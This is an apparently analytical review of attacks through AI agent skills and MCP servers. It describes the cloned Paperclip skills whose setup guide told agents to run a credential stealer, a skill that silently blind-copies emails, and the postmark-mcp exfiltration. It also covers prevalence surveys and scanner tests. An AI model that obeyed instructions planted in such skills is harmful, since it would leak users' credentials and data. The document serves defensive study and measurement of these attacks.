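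On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven folders in the repository. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and gave the agent a command that would download and run a credential stealer. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so someone who read only those files would not have seen the command. Some skills also referred agents to other skills, which gave an agent several routes to the guide.

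The stealer searched more than 100 locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and similar secrets. Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and watched the attacker's server deliver the stealer, which then collected credentials. This was strong evidence that the attack worked, although it came from Zenity's machines, not a victim's.

The skills appeared on skills.sh's trending list on the day they turned malicious, and again later in July. Zenity noticed them on 1 August, and their hosts removed them within twelve hours of its report. The malicious version had been available for about three weeks. The same attacker had also uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, where defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Detection took much longer on skills.sh, but the PyPI packages may have been easier to detect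 because they contained the stealer itself, while the skills contained only instructions for fetching it.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names apparently reserved for later attacks.

### Why downloads are not victims

The cloned Paperclip skills accumulated more than 1.7 million installations on skills.sh. Zenity calculated that total by adding the counters for a whole family of skills, and warns that it does not represent unique users. Li and colleagues instead attribute the figure to a single skill.

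The counts for individual skills suggest that the total of 1.7 million installations may include a lot of double counting. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installations and the six skills together had 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. The counts would be this similar if people usually installed all six at once from the same repository. Later in the campaign, several counters stood near 300,000, so the number of separate installations may have been closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. Some of those could have been repeats by the same person or an automated system.

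An installation also did not necessarily lead to theft. Copies from before 11 July were clean, unless the user later updated them. A malicious copy led to theft only if the agent reached the setup guide and ran its command, or if the user installed the attacker's version of Paperclip.

Attackers can also inflate download counts. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack, a technology news site, that he had been able to push his own test skill past 4,000 downloads because ClawHub did not check for repeated requests. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let an attacker put any skill at the top of ClawHub's rankings. Inflated counts could put users at risk because, according to Tencent, OpenClaw agents that chose skills for themselves favoured those with the most downloads.

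Automated traffic can produce high download counts without any fraud. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that in an experiment on npm, each new version of a test package received about 135 downloads, even when only the version number had changed.

### MCP servers and confirmed losses

The best-documented attack through an MCP server in these reports took place on npm in 2025. Someone copied code that the email company Postmark had published on GitHub and released it as a package called `postmark-mcp`. According to Koi, the package worked properly for 15 versions, and developers recommended it to their colleagues. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. Postmark confirmed that the package had impersonated it and stolen users' emails, and said it had never published its MCP server on npm.

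Koi's Idan Dardikman thought this was probably the first malicious MCP server detected in real use. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports his estimate that it affected about 300 organisations, assuming that 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. This is a guess at the possible scale of the theft, and it treats each active download as a different organisation.

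Tencent attributes 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to ClawHavoc. It cites no source for either number, and the original reports by Koi and Snyk contain no estimate of the money stolen. The $2.3 million should not count as a confirmed loss until someone traces it to victims' reports or blockchain transactions.

These reports give much stronger evidence that the attacks work than of how much damage they have done. None of them names an organisation that confirmed losing data or money, though victims may have good reasons to stay silent, and a company that discovers a stolen key may not know which skill took it.

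Li and colleagues' review of seven security incidents involving skills also includes only two clear criminal attacks, ClawHavoc and the campaign that Zenity found. The other five are vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations, including one in June in which a harmless-looking skill reached more than 26,000 agents.

In another demonstration, Cato CTRL, a security research team, built a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs but downloaded and ran ransomware. In a third, Mitiga researchers published a supposed testing tool on skills.sh that copied a project's entire codebase to an outside server after four interactions with the user, without leaving anything in the audit log. The review does not include every incident, because it left out those whose root cause matched one already on the list and did not cover attacks through MCP servers alone.

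All the cases described here involved skills or an MCP server that users installed, so they provide no evidence about agents hosted by their sellers. Attacks on hosted agents could be harder for outsiders to document, because the code and instructions stay on the seller's machines, where independent researchers cannot collect and examine them as they did on ClawHub.

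## Surveys of marketplace listings and why their counts disagree

Case reports show that malicious skills exist, but an organisation deciding whether to allow skills also needs to know how common malicious ones are. Several research groups have tried to measure this, each collecting thousands of skills and examining them with a single method. The share they report as having some security problem ranges from 0.16% to almost half. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted, and the rest from how it reached a verdict and which listings it collected. These surveys cover skills, so their rates do not apply to MCP servers or to agents hosted by their sellers.

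### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Two surveys with Yi Liu as a lead author drew on the same two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp, but produced very different figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu and colleagues) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, kept 31,132 after filtering, and classified 26.1% of those as vulnerable. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and confirmed that 157 of them, about 0.16%, were malicious.

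In the December survey, "vulnerable" covered deliberate attacks, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that might be dangerous even if nobody meant harm. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not reliably tell these apart. A skill could count if it had any one of 14 patterns. One pattern was collecting API keys from the user's environment. Another was an unpinned dependency, meaning that the skill installs outside software without fixing the version, so a later malicious release could be installed automatically. Unpinned dependencies are common in ordinary software, and the researchers rated them as poor hygiene rather than a sign of malice.

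To find the patterns, the team used a rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters to pick out 12,847 candidates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reviewed each candidate and classified 8,126 skills as vulnerable. To check the method, the researchers read 200 skills themselves. The method flagged 60 of these, 52 of which the researchers also judged vulnerable (a precision of 86.7%), and missed 11 others that they judged vulnerable (a recall of 82.5%).

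These two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Multiplying 26.1% by the precision (0.867) removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall (0.825) adds back the missed skills, which gives about 27.4%. The team estimated the true rate at 23% to 30%. The 26.1% figure is therefore a fairly sound measure of how many skills met the team's definition of vulnerable, and it is high because that definition is broad.

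The same survey reported that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This figure counts skills that matched those patterns, whether or not they were malicious. The team assigned each pattern a severity before looking at any skills, so a legitimate penetration-testing tool that reads credentials could receive the same rating as malware that steals them. Four of the eight false alarms in the validation sample were legitimate security tools.

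The January survey gives a strong reason to doubt that 5.2% of skills were malicious. At that rate, the 98,380 skills would have included about 5,100 malicious ones, and the researchers confirmed 157. They used a much stricter test, which had three stages:

1. They searched every skill for suspicious patterns in its code and instructions, using a language model for the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
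2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the logs and code of those 762. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged that it was.

Most of the 605 skills that failed the last stage were harmless tools, such as credential managers, that had a reason to access sensitive things. The 157 that passed included a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's machine and an email skill with instructions to blind-copy every message to an outside address without mentioning it.

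A test this strict misses attacks. Each run was limited to 60 seconds, so malware that waited longer or detected the container could escape notice. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that unfolded over several sessions. If the same share holds for all 4,130, the survey missed about 78 malicious skills, and the overall rate rises to 0.24%.

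Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that had not fired during the test. A dormant trigger might be malicious or just an ordinary feature that needs a particular input. If all these skills were malicious, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 4.2%. The true rate could be even higher, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

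### Skills that could do harm

A skill can also be dangerous without malice or coding mistakes, because it gives an agent a reason to use powerful access. *Beyond Maliciousness*, published in October 2026, measured this danger separately from intent. The study scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August. A language model read each complete package, then an agent ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox while the researchers recorded what happened.

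The study reports three figures for the same listings, so the differences between them come from the definitions alone:

- 70.2% had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands, writing files or reading credentials.
- 49.0% carried what the study calls risk, for example because private data could leave the machine or because the skill relied on unvetted outside components.
- 5.4% received a threat verdict, meaning that a model's score for malicious intent passed a threshold. The scanner labelled 206 listings malicious and 132 suspicious.

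The paper describes a hypothetical skill that reads a local report, takes an API token from the user's environment and uploads the report to an outside service. It can run commands, read files, use credentials and reach the network. The upload might be something an organisation wants or it might be theft, depending on where the report goes and whether anyone authorised it. In the survey, 397 listings had access to both credentials and the network. Among the listings in the two highest bands for potential damage, four in five had a benign verdict.

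Even the 5.4% is not a count of confirmed attacks. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which people use for authorised testing as well as for break-ins. The researchers had not finished checking the flagged listings by hand, so they gave no precision figure. They read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had labelled benign and found no threats, which puts the share of threats among benign-labelled listings below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. But there were 5,971 such listings, so the scanner could still have missed up to about 125 threats, compared with the 206 listings it labelled malicious.

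Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, employs several of the paper's authors. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that no third party evaluated the scanner. They have not released the scan reports or the names of the flagged listings, so outsiders cannot check the verdicts.

Static analysis of the packages flagged 303 listings and running them in a sandbox flagged 44, but only 11 listings appeared in both sets. One reason for the difference is that a single session uses only a small part of what a skill can do. Half of the listings contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the researchers recorded a shell in use for only about one in twelve. The sandbox results also included false positives, and most skills ran without a control session to separate the skill's behaviour from the test agent's.

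This helps explain the low count in the January survey, which counted a skill only if it looked suspicious on inspection and then misbehaved within a minute. Applying a similar two-part test to the October data leaves 11 of 6,309 listings, or 0.17%, close to the January rate of 0.16%. The two studies used different scanners and samples, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that much of the gap between 5.4% and 0.16% could come from different standards of proof.

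### Skills that a scanner flags

The highest figures for supposedly malicious skills come from the marketplaces' own scanners. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces around March 2026. The marketplaces had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory as suspicious. The paper sometimes calls these skills malicious, although ClawHub did not block skills it rated only as suspicious.

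These rates depend heavily on the scanner and, when a survey uses several, on how many must agree to flag a skill. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, or 31%, while all five flagged only 33, or 0.12%.

Scanners also tend to overstate how common rare problems are. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches both but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 20 harmless skills along with the 2 malicious ones. A survey that counted every flag would report a rate of 2.2%, eleven times the true rate.

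A report from the security company Snyk shows that manual checking reduces this problem. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills that had appeared on ClawHub by 3 February 2026. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). An issue was critical if it involved prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The download rule produced the most findings, and it could flag a program hosted by an unfamiliar GitHub user as well as known malware.

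The Snyk researchers then confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9% of the total) were malicious. They did not have time to review everything the scanner had flagged, so 76 is a minimum. The remaining 458 skills with critical issues are a mixture of unreviewed attacks and false alarms, and the researchers don't say how many there are of each.

Snyk's report also states that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the researchers found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so any skill the scanner missed had little chance of entering the test.

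VirusTotal reports a larger count in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which gives the main results from Part III of the company's series on malicious skills. By October, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills submitted to it and classified 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. In 62% of the malicious skills, the harmful part was entirely in plain-language instructions, with no malicious code.

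VirusTotal also defines malicious more broadly than theft or malware. It counted a skill for looking up health statistics that ended with an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. Some of the samples were demonstrations, including one that listed Snyk's research group as its author and only opened the calculator. VirusTotal counted these because someone had submitted them as installable skills and the same technique could carry a harmful instruction. The January survey, by contrast, required evidence of intentional abuse.

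### How the surrounding repository changes a verdict

Scanners usually examine a skill by itself, although many skills belong to a larger software project. A skill that reads cloud credentials may look alarming alone but make sense in the repository of a tool that manages cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how often such context explains a scanner's warning.

They began with skills that both a Cisco scanner and one they had built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 had rated as high risk. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository containing it. They drew 3,000 at random from the pairs with usable context and were able to copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then read the skill, the project's README and up to three other files, and assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

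About 72% of the skills matched the subject of their repository at least moderately well. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious once the project was taken into account. The check cost about one cent per pair, which would make it practical for a marketplace to run regularly.

The result is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't directly disprove the marketplaces' figures of 46.8%, 23% and 6%. The researchers chose the pairs using their own two scanners, not the marketplaces' flags. They also had to exclude ClawHub because its skills have no surrounding GitHub repository, so the study doesn't show how many of the flags on ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest rate, were justified.

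The 0.52% is also a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not comparable with the January survey's 0.16% of all skills. Extending it to all 8,153 pairs gives about 42 suspicious ones, from a collection of more than 200,000 skills outside ClawHub. That is a very low rate, but the researchers applied the context check only to skills that both scanners had flagged.

A skill can be malicious even if its repository is believable. In the skills.sh campaign that Zenity reported, the attacker copied a genuine project and later added a malicious setup guide to the copy. Those skills would have matched their repository closely, and a model that read only 100 lines from each of three files could easily have missed the guide. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could exploit this weakness.

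Two researchers manually reviewed only 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. Finding no malicious repositories in a sample that small is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 15% among flagged repositories. This still supports the finding that most flags were false alarms, but the precise figure of 0.52% depends on the model's judgement.

### Which listings each survey included

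| Survey and date of collection | Listings | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp | Vulnerable: deliberate, careless or potentially dangerous | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Same survey | Same listings | At least one high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 on the same two sites | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
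| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, to 3 February 2026 | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub | At least one critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 (13.4%) |
| Same survey | Same listings | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, about March 2026 | Skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | 46.8%, 23% and 6% |
| Same survey | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository, none from ClawHub | Still suspicious after a model read the repository | 15 (0.52% of flagged pairs) |
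| *Beyond Maliciousness*, July and August 2026 | 6,309 on skillsmp and ClawHub | At least one elevated capability | 4,431 (70.2%) |
| Same survey | Same listings | Risk | 3,089 (49.0%) |
| Same survey | Same listings | Threat verdict, malicious or suspicious | 338 (5.4%) |
| VirusTotal, to October 2026 | 35,878 submitted to VirusTotal | Classified as malicious | 6,637 (18.5%) |

Definitions explain only some of the differences in the table. The 1.9% that Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand is about twelve times the January survey's 0.16%, although both figures cover confirmed malicious skills. The two groups drew on different marketplaces, and Snyk's data included listings that were no longer available.

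Including or excluding removed listings can change a survey's count considerably. Of the 76 malicious skills in Snyk's report, only eight were still on ClawHub when the company published it, so a crawl of the live site that day would have missed the other 68. In the December survey, Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of their initial collection, because the repositories were no longer available. They warned that malicious skills were probably more likely than others to have disappeared, which would make their figures too low. A history of uploads is a better measure of how often attackers try, while a crawl of live listings is closer to what a user would encounter that day.

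The popularity of the listings sampled can also affect the threat rate. *Beyond Maliciousness* left out ClawHub's most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and skills that nobody used, so its rates don't describe the marketplace as a whole. Its first 862 listings had a threat rate of 6.3%. The rate fell to 3.6% when more listings from different download bands brought the total to 2,362.

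The rate of security issues among popular skills may matter more to users than the rate among all listings, since a small number of skills could account for most installations. Snyk found no critical issues in the top 100 skills on skills.sh, but the cloned skills in Zenity's report later appeared on the same site's trending list.

Duplicates affect both the number of malicious skills and the total number of listings. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from their four sources and had 238,180 left after removing identical copies, so about a fifth were repeats. The January total of 98,380 adds the results from two sites that both index public GitHub repositories, so some skills are probably counted twice. Snyk counted multiple versions of one skill as a single listing, but counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under another name or account. Counting these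 copies is reasonable when estimating a user's chance of encountering a malicious skill, but much less so when estimating the number of attackers.

Grouping skills by repository raises the figures further. In one tally of 62,219 skills on skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 19.3% of the skills, but at least one skill in 45.9% of the repositories. A repository with many skills has more chances of a false alarm, so a large and reputable project can easily be counted as flagged.

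Malicious skills often come from very few publishers. In the January survey, one publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines of text. Without that publisher, the malicious rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

That publisher also accounts for the apparent difference between the two marketplaces. The researchers confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 on skillsmp (0.19%) and 21 among 25,187 on skills.rest (0.08%), so the rate on skillsmp was more than twice as high. Judging by its identifier, the publisher's skills were on skillsmp. Without them, skillsmp has 51 malicious skills, or 0.07%, slightly below the rate on skills.rest.

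On ClawHub, a few accounts had an even larger effect in early February 2026. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of the month were malicious. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports hundreds of actively malicious skills from the same period. According to Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector*, VirusTotal had analysed 3,016 skills and traced 314 malicious ones to a single account. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that VirusTotal's broader group of "hundreds" with malicious characteristics ranged from insecure coding to clear malice, so some of them may have been merely careless.

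Koi's audit from that week found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub (11.9%) were malicious, but 335 of them belonged to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. Excluding those leaves 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which matches the January survey's rate after adding an estimate for missed attacks. The high percentages from February therefore mostly reflect how many skills one group of attackers had uploaded before anyone removed them.

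VirusTotal's later figure of 18.5% has a different sampling problem, because its 35,878 skills are not a random sample of any marketplace. They are the skills that reached the service, where anyone can check a file they find suspicious. Researchers also upload samples they already know to be malicious, and several of VirusTotal's examples are copies of one another. The collection is still useful for studying how malicious skills work.

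All these figures are also going out of date quickly. When Liu and colleagues repeated their January crawl later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills. A rate from the first three months of a new format may not hold for a catalogue of more than a million skills.

### A range for malicious and careless listings

Based on the surveys, about 0.1% to 3% of listed skills are malicious in ordinary periods. The lower end comes from the January survey, whether or not its largest publisher is counted. The upper end comes from the October scanner, which labelled 206 listings, or 3.3% of its sample, as malicious. The lower figures are better supported because people examined the code and watched what it did, while people have not yet fully checked the October verdicts. During a mass upload, the malicious share of a single marketplace can exceed 10% until the operator removes the listings.

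If an organisation installed 50 skills chosen at random, its chance of installing at least one malicious skill would be roughly 10% at the low end of the range, where 0.2% of skills are malicious, and 78% at the high end, where 3% are. Real users don't choose at random. Their risk could be lower if they favour established publishers, or higher if they search for the cryptocurrency tools that attackers often imitate.

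Carelessly written skills are much more common than malicious ones. By broad definitions, between a quarter and a half of listings have a weakness or a degree of access that deserves attention. The December survey's 26.1% is at the lower end and includes some malicious skills, though too few to change the figure much. Snyk found an issue of some severity in 36.8% of the skills it scanned. In the October survey, 2,830 listings, or 45% of the total, had at least one unpinned dependency, so counting that alone as a vulnerability would put the figure near the top of the range.

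Narrower definitions of carelessness give much smaller numbers. Snyk found that 7.1% of ClawHub skills handled credentials improperly, for example by having the agent print a password. It found passwords or keys written directly into 34 skills, a little under 1%. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the credentials they found in 238,180 skills still worked, and 12 did.

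## Tests of the scanners that vet listings

Marketplaces use scanners to decide which listings to publish, and the researchers who surveyed listings used them to choose which skills to examine closely. Researchers test a scanner by running it on listings already known to be malicious or harmless. The detection rate is the share of malicious listings it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Anyone reviewing a flagged listing also needs to know the scanner's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision can be low in a marketplace even when the scanner does well in a laboratory.

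### How scanners reach a verdict

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners that examine skills before installation. Five used only fixed rules, one asked a language model for a verdict, and three combined these methods.

A rule-based scanner searches the files for patterns. The simplest rules match text, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Signatures match fragments of known malware. More elaborate rules analyse the structure of the code and can trace a value from the line that reads it to the line that sends it somewhere. Rule-based scanning is fast, and the same files always produce the same result. But the rules don't take a skill's purpose into account. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, an article by the security company CertiK, describes a rule that ClawHub used in March 2026. The rule raised a critical finding when code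 both read environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys, and contacted the network. Malware that steals keys does this, but so do many ordinary tools that log in to an online service.

A language model can compare what a skill claims to do with what its files contain. ClawHub's instructions to its reviewing model in March said, "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." They also said that a benign verdict did not mean a skill was safe. A model can assess instructions written in plain language, which contained the harmful part of most of the malicious skills VirusTotal reported. However, its verdict may change with the model or the wording of the prompt, and longer skills cost more to review.

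NVIDIA's SkillSpector is one of the scanners that supply findings to ClawHub. According to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, it checks for 64 patterns with fast rules by default, and users can add a language model for questions that depend on intent. It also looks up known vulnerabilities in a public database and gives each skill a risk score from 0 to 100.

A sandbox scanner runs the listing on an isolated machine and records what the listing does. It can catch a theft that was not apparent from the files, but only if the theft happens during that run.

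### Alarms about MCP servers

Many published MCP servers do not start, so researchers have often had to judge them from their code or from a small working sample. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection called MCPZoo. They used AI agents to turn public code repositories into running servers. The agents worked out what each server needed, tried to start it, and diagnosed and repaired any failures. The team confirmed that servers worked by exchanging real protocol messages with them. By July 2026 MCPZoo held 64,611 distinct servers, more than 37,288 of which researchers could run and observe.

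Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave clearly inconsistent results, so a server's rating depended partly on which scanner was used.

Halving 96.89% doesn't give the true share of risky servers, because the researchers measured the precision of individual alerts and one server can have several. If a server has three alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is correct. Even so, a scanner that flags 97 of every 100 servers does very little to help an organisation choose between them.

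Another set of checks produced a much lower figure. *Same Name, Different Server* reports at least one finding for 15.2% of 14,353 servers and a high-severity finding for 11.1%. Correcting for the measured precision of each type of check lowered the high-severity share to about 7.6%. The researchers found no tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description). This puts the upper limit on the rate of poisoning at 0.027% with 95% confidence, provided that the scanner would have recognised poisoning when it was there.

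MCP scanners have missed most attacks in at least one controlled test. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the study, ten for each of twelve types of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, detected only four of the servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The test is from September 2025, so current versions may do better.

Language models can raise many false alarms when they look for vulnerabilities. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were exploitable, so a developer would have to investigate about 24 reports to find one that an attacker could use. Some of the others may still be worth fixing.

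Running the servers would settle some of these doubts but is hard to do thoroughly. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tested 100 popular repositories but could run only some of them. Many tools need particular arguments, credentials or existing data before they do anything revealing. For example, a tool that searches customer records has nothing to leak if the sandbox contains no records.

### Running a skill and following the data

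SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, runs a skill and tracks where sensitive data goes:

1. An agent loads the skill inside a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, and carries out its instructions, including any that the skill writes during the run.
2. If the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the sandbox supplies a unique marker in place of the contents. The real secret is never exposed.
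3. The sandbox records which programs read and write each file. When a program has read marked data, everything it writes afterwards counts as sensitive too. If the marker enters the model's context and later appears in its output, the sandbox can trace that output to the original file.
4. The sandbox reports a violation if marked data goes to a network address that is not on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

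The markers mainly prevent false alarms. A deployment tool may read a credential and contact the network without sending the credential anywhere it shouldn't go. When the researchers switched the tracking off and judged skills only by what they accessed, the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, while detection barely changed.

With tracking on, SkillDetonate detected about 97% of the synthetic attacks in a benchmark called SkillJect and 87% of real malicious skills. Both figures include disguised versions of the skills, which passed most of the install-time scanners the team tested.

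In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not follow it, so the attack never took place in the sandbox. A cautious agent is therefore a poor detector, because its refusal protects the test machine but leaves no malicious behavior to observe. Some of the other missed skills depended on a server that had gone offline or an account that the researchers had not set up, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

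The 87% comes from 622 skills in a collection of 703. The researchers left out the other 81 because they could not reproduce the attacks in a single Linux sandbox, but a marketplace would have to deal with those skills too. If all 81 counted as missed, detection of the skills in their original form would fall from 87.6% to about 78%.

The 2% false-alarm rate has less evidence behind it. It comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless test cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 5.7%. The interval should probably be wider, because the 150 cases appear to be three versions each of 50 skills. All of them came from the benchmark, and the test on real skills included no harmless ones.

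SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for a Cisco scanner the researchers also tested. One machine would need 177 days to run 100,000 skills in sequence, but 100 machines could finish in under two days. A large marketplace could do this once, but repeating it every day would be much harder.

### Reading only the passages that matter

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, tried to make model-based review cheaper. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, uses a language model's attention weights, numbers that indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of a text as it processes another part. They reasoned that a malicious instruction can only work if the agent's model attends to it. They therefore used a small model to find the passages that attract the most attention and had a more capable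 model read only those.

The detector splits a skill into passages at its headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. The small model then reads the whole skill, followed by a prompt that asks it to understand the instructions. For each token *i*, which is a word or part of a word, the detector calculates *A(i)*, the average attention that the token receives across the model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum over its tokens:

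score(passage) = Σ *A(i)*

A DeepSeek model estimates the probability that each of the five highest-scoring passages contains a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if any of these probabilities exceeds a set threshold.

In a laboratory test on 141 skills, 21 of them malicious, the five selected passages included the malicious one 86% of the time. Selecting passages by counting suspicious keywords did equally well. The complete detector raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless skills but caught only 11 of the 21 malicious ones, because the DeepSeek model often classified the malicious passage as harmless even when it was selected. The model caught 10 without the selection step, so the test gives little reason to think that using attention to select passages improves detection. The main benefit of doing so in this test was lower cost.

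The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh and a third marketplace, LobeHub. Running the DeepSeek model cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full. Two reviewers examined 359 skills that Locate-and-Judge or the full reading had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms, which gives the reported precision of 83%.

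That figure leaves out 80 offensive security tools and 121 skills on which the reviewers could not agree. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359. Even if every disputed skill were malicious, the share would be 70%. A marketplace can't leave disputed cases out of its results, because it has to decide whether to publish them.

Locate-and-Judge found 62 of the 65 malicious skills in a sample, while two existing scanners, SkillSpector and Cisco's, found 13 and 10. However, the sample included only skills that Locate-and-Judge or the full reading had already flagged, so it left out any attacks that only the other scanners could catch. Locate-and-Judge also wrongly flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills in the sample, compared with 1 for SkillSpector and none for Cisco's scanner.

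The results for Cisco's scanner varied greatly with the test set. It found 15% of the malicious skills in this sample, but 98.6% of the 622 real ones that Ji and colleagues tested in their original form. It also did better than SkillDetonate on those skills. The two teams may have configured it differently, since its language model is optional, but either test alone would give a buyer a very misleading idea of the product.

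### Different models, different verdicts

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of a skill among several AI agents. In the first of three stages, existing security tools look for malicious code, vulnerable dependencies and unreasonable permissions, and any one of them can block the skill.

The next stage compares the capabilities declared in the documentation with those found in the code. Each declared capability is recorded as a resource and a level of access, such as "files, read". The comparison identifies skills that request more access than they use and skills that have hidden functions. The last stage looks for dangerous combinations with other skills. For example, one skill might output text from an unchecked source while another passes its input straight to the command line.

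In March 2026 Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. SkillProbe approved about 70% of them (9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones) and rejected none. The remaining 30.4% received a conditional verdict, which means that they had small discrepancies or needed human review. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more than 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit.

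The team also had eight language models run the same audit on the 20 most popular skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55% of them, while GPT-5.2-Codex and Nex-N1.1 approved 95%. All eight models gave `nano-banana-pro` a conditional verdict, but their verdicts on several other skills differed. The researchers had no independently verified answers, so nobody can tell whether the strictest model was the most accurate or just too strict. The 30.4% figure came from a single model, Nex-N1, and could have been very different with another.

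The check for combinations addresses a gap in reviewing skills one at a time, but the researchers' map of the results is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows 75,373 links among 499 risky skills. The researchers linked any two skills that shared a type of risk, so two skills that could both leak data would be linked even if neither ever received anything from the other.

### How many flags are correct

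SkillDetonate's laboratory results are among the best for any of these scanners, so they are useful for estimating what a marketplace could expect. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 listings and 0.16% are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed in their January survey. The scanner detects 97% of malicious listings and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones.

There are 160 malicious listings, and the scanner flags about 155 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,840 harmless listings, or about 2,000. Only 155 of roughly 2,150 flags are correct, which is about 7%. In general, if *p* is the malicious share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

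precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

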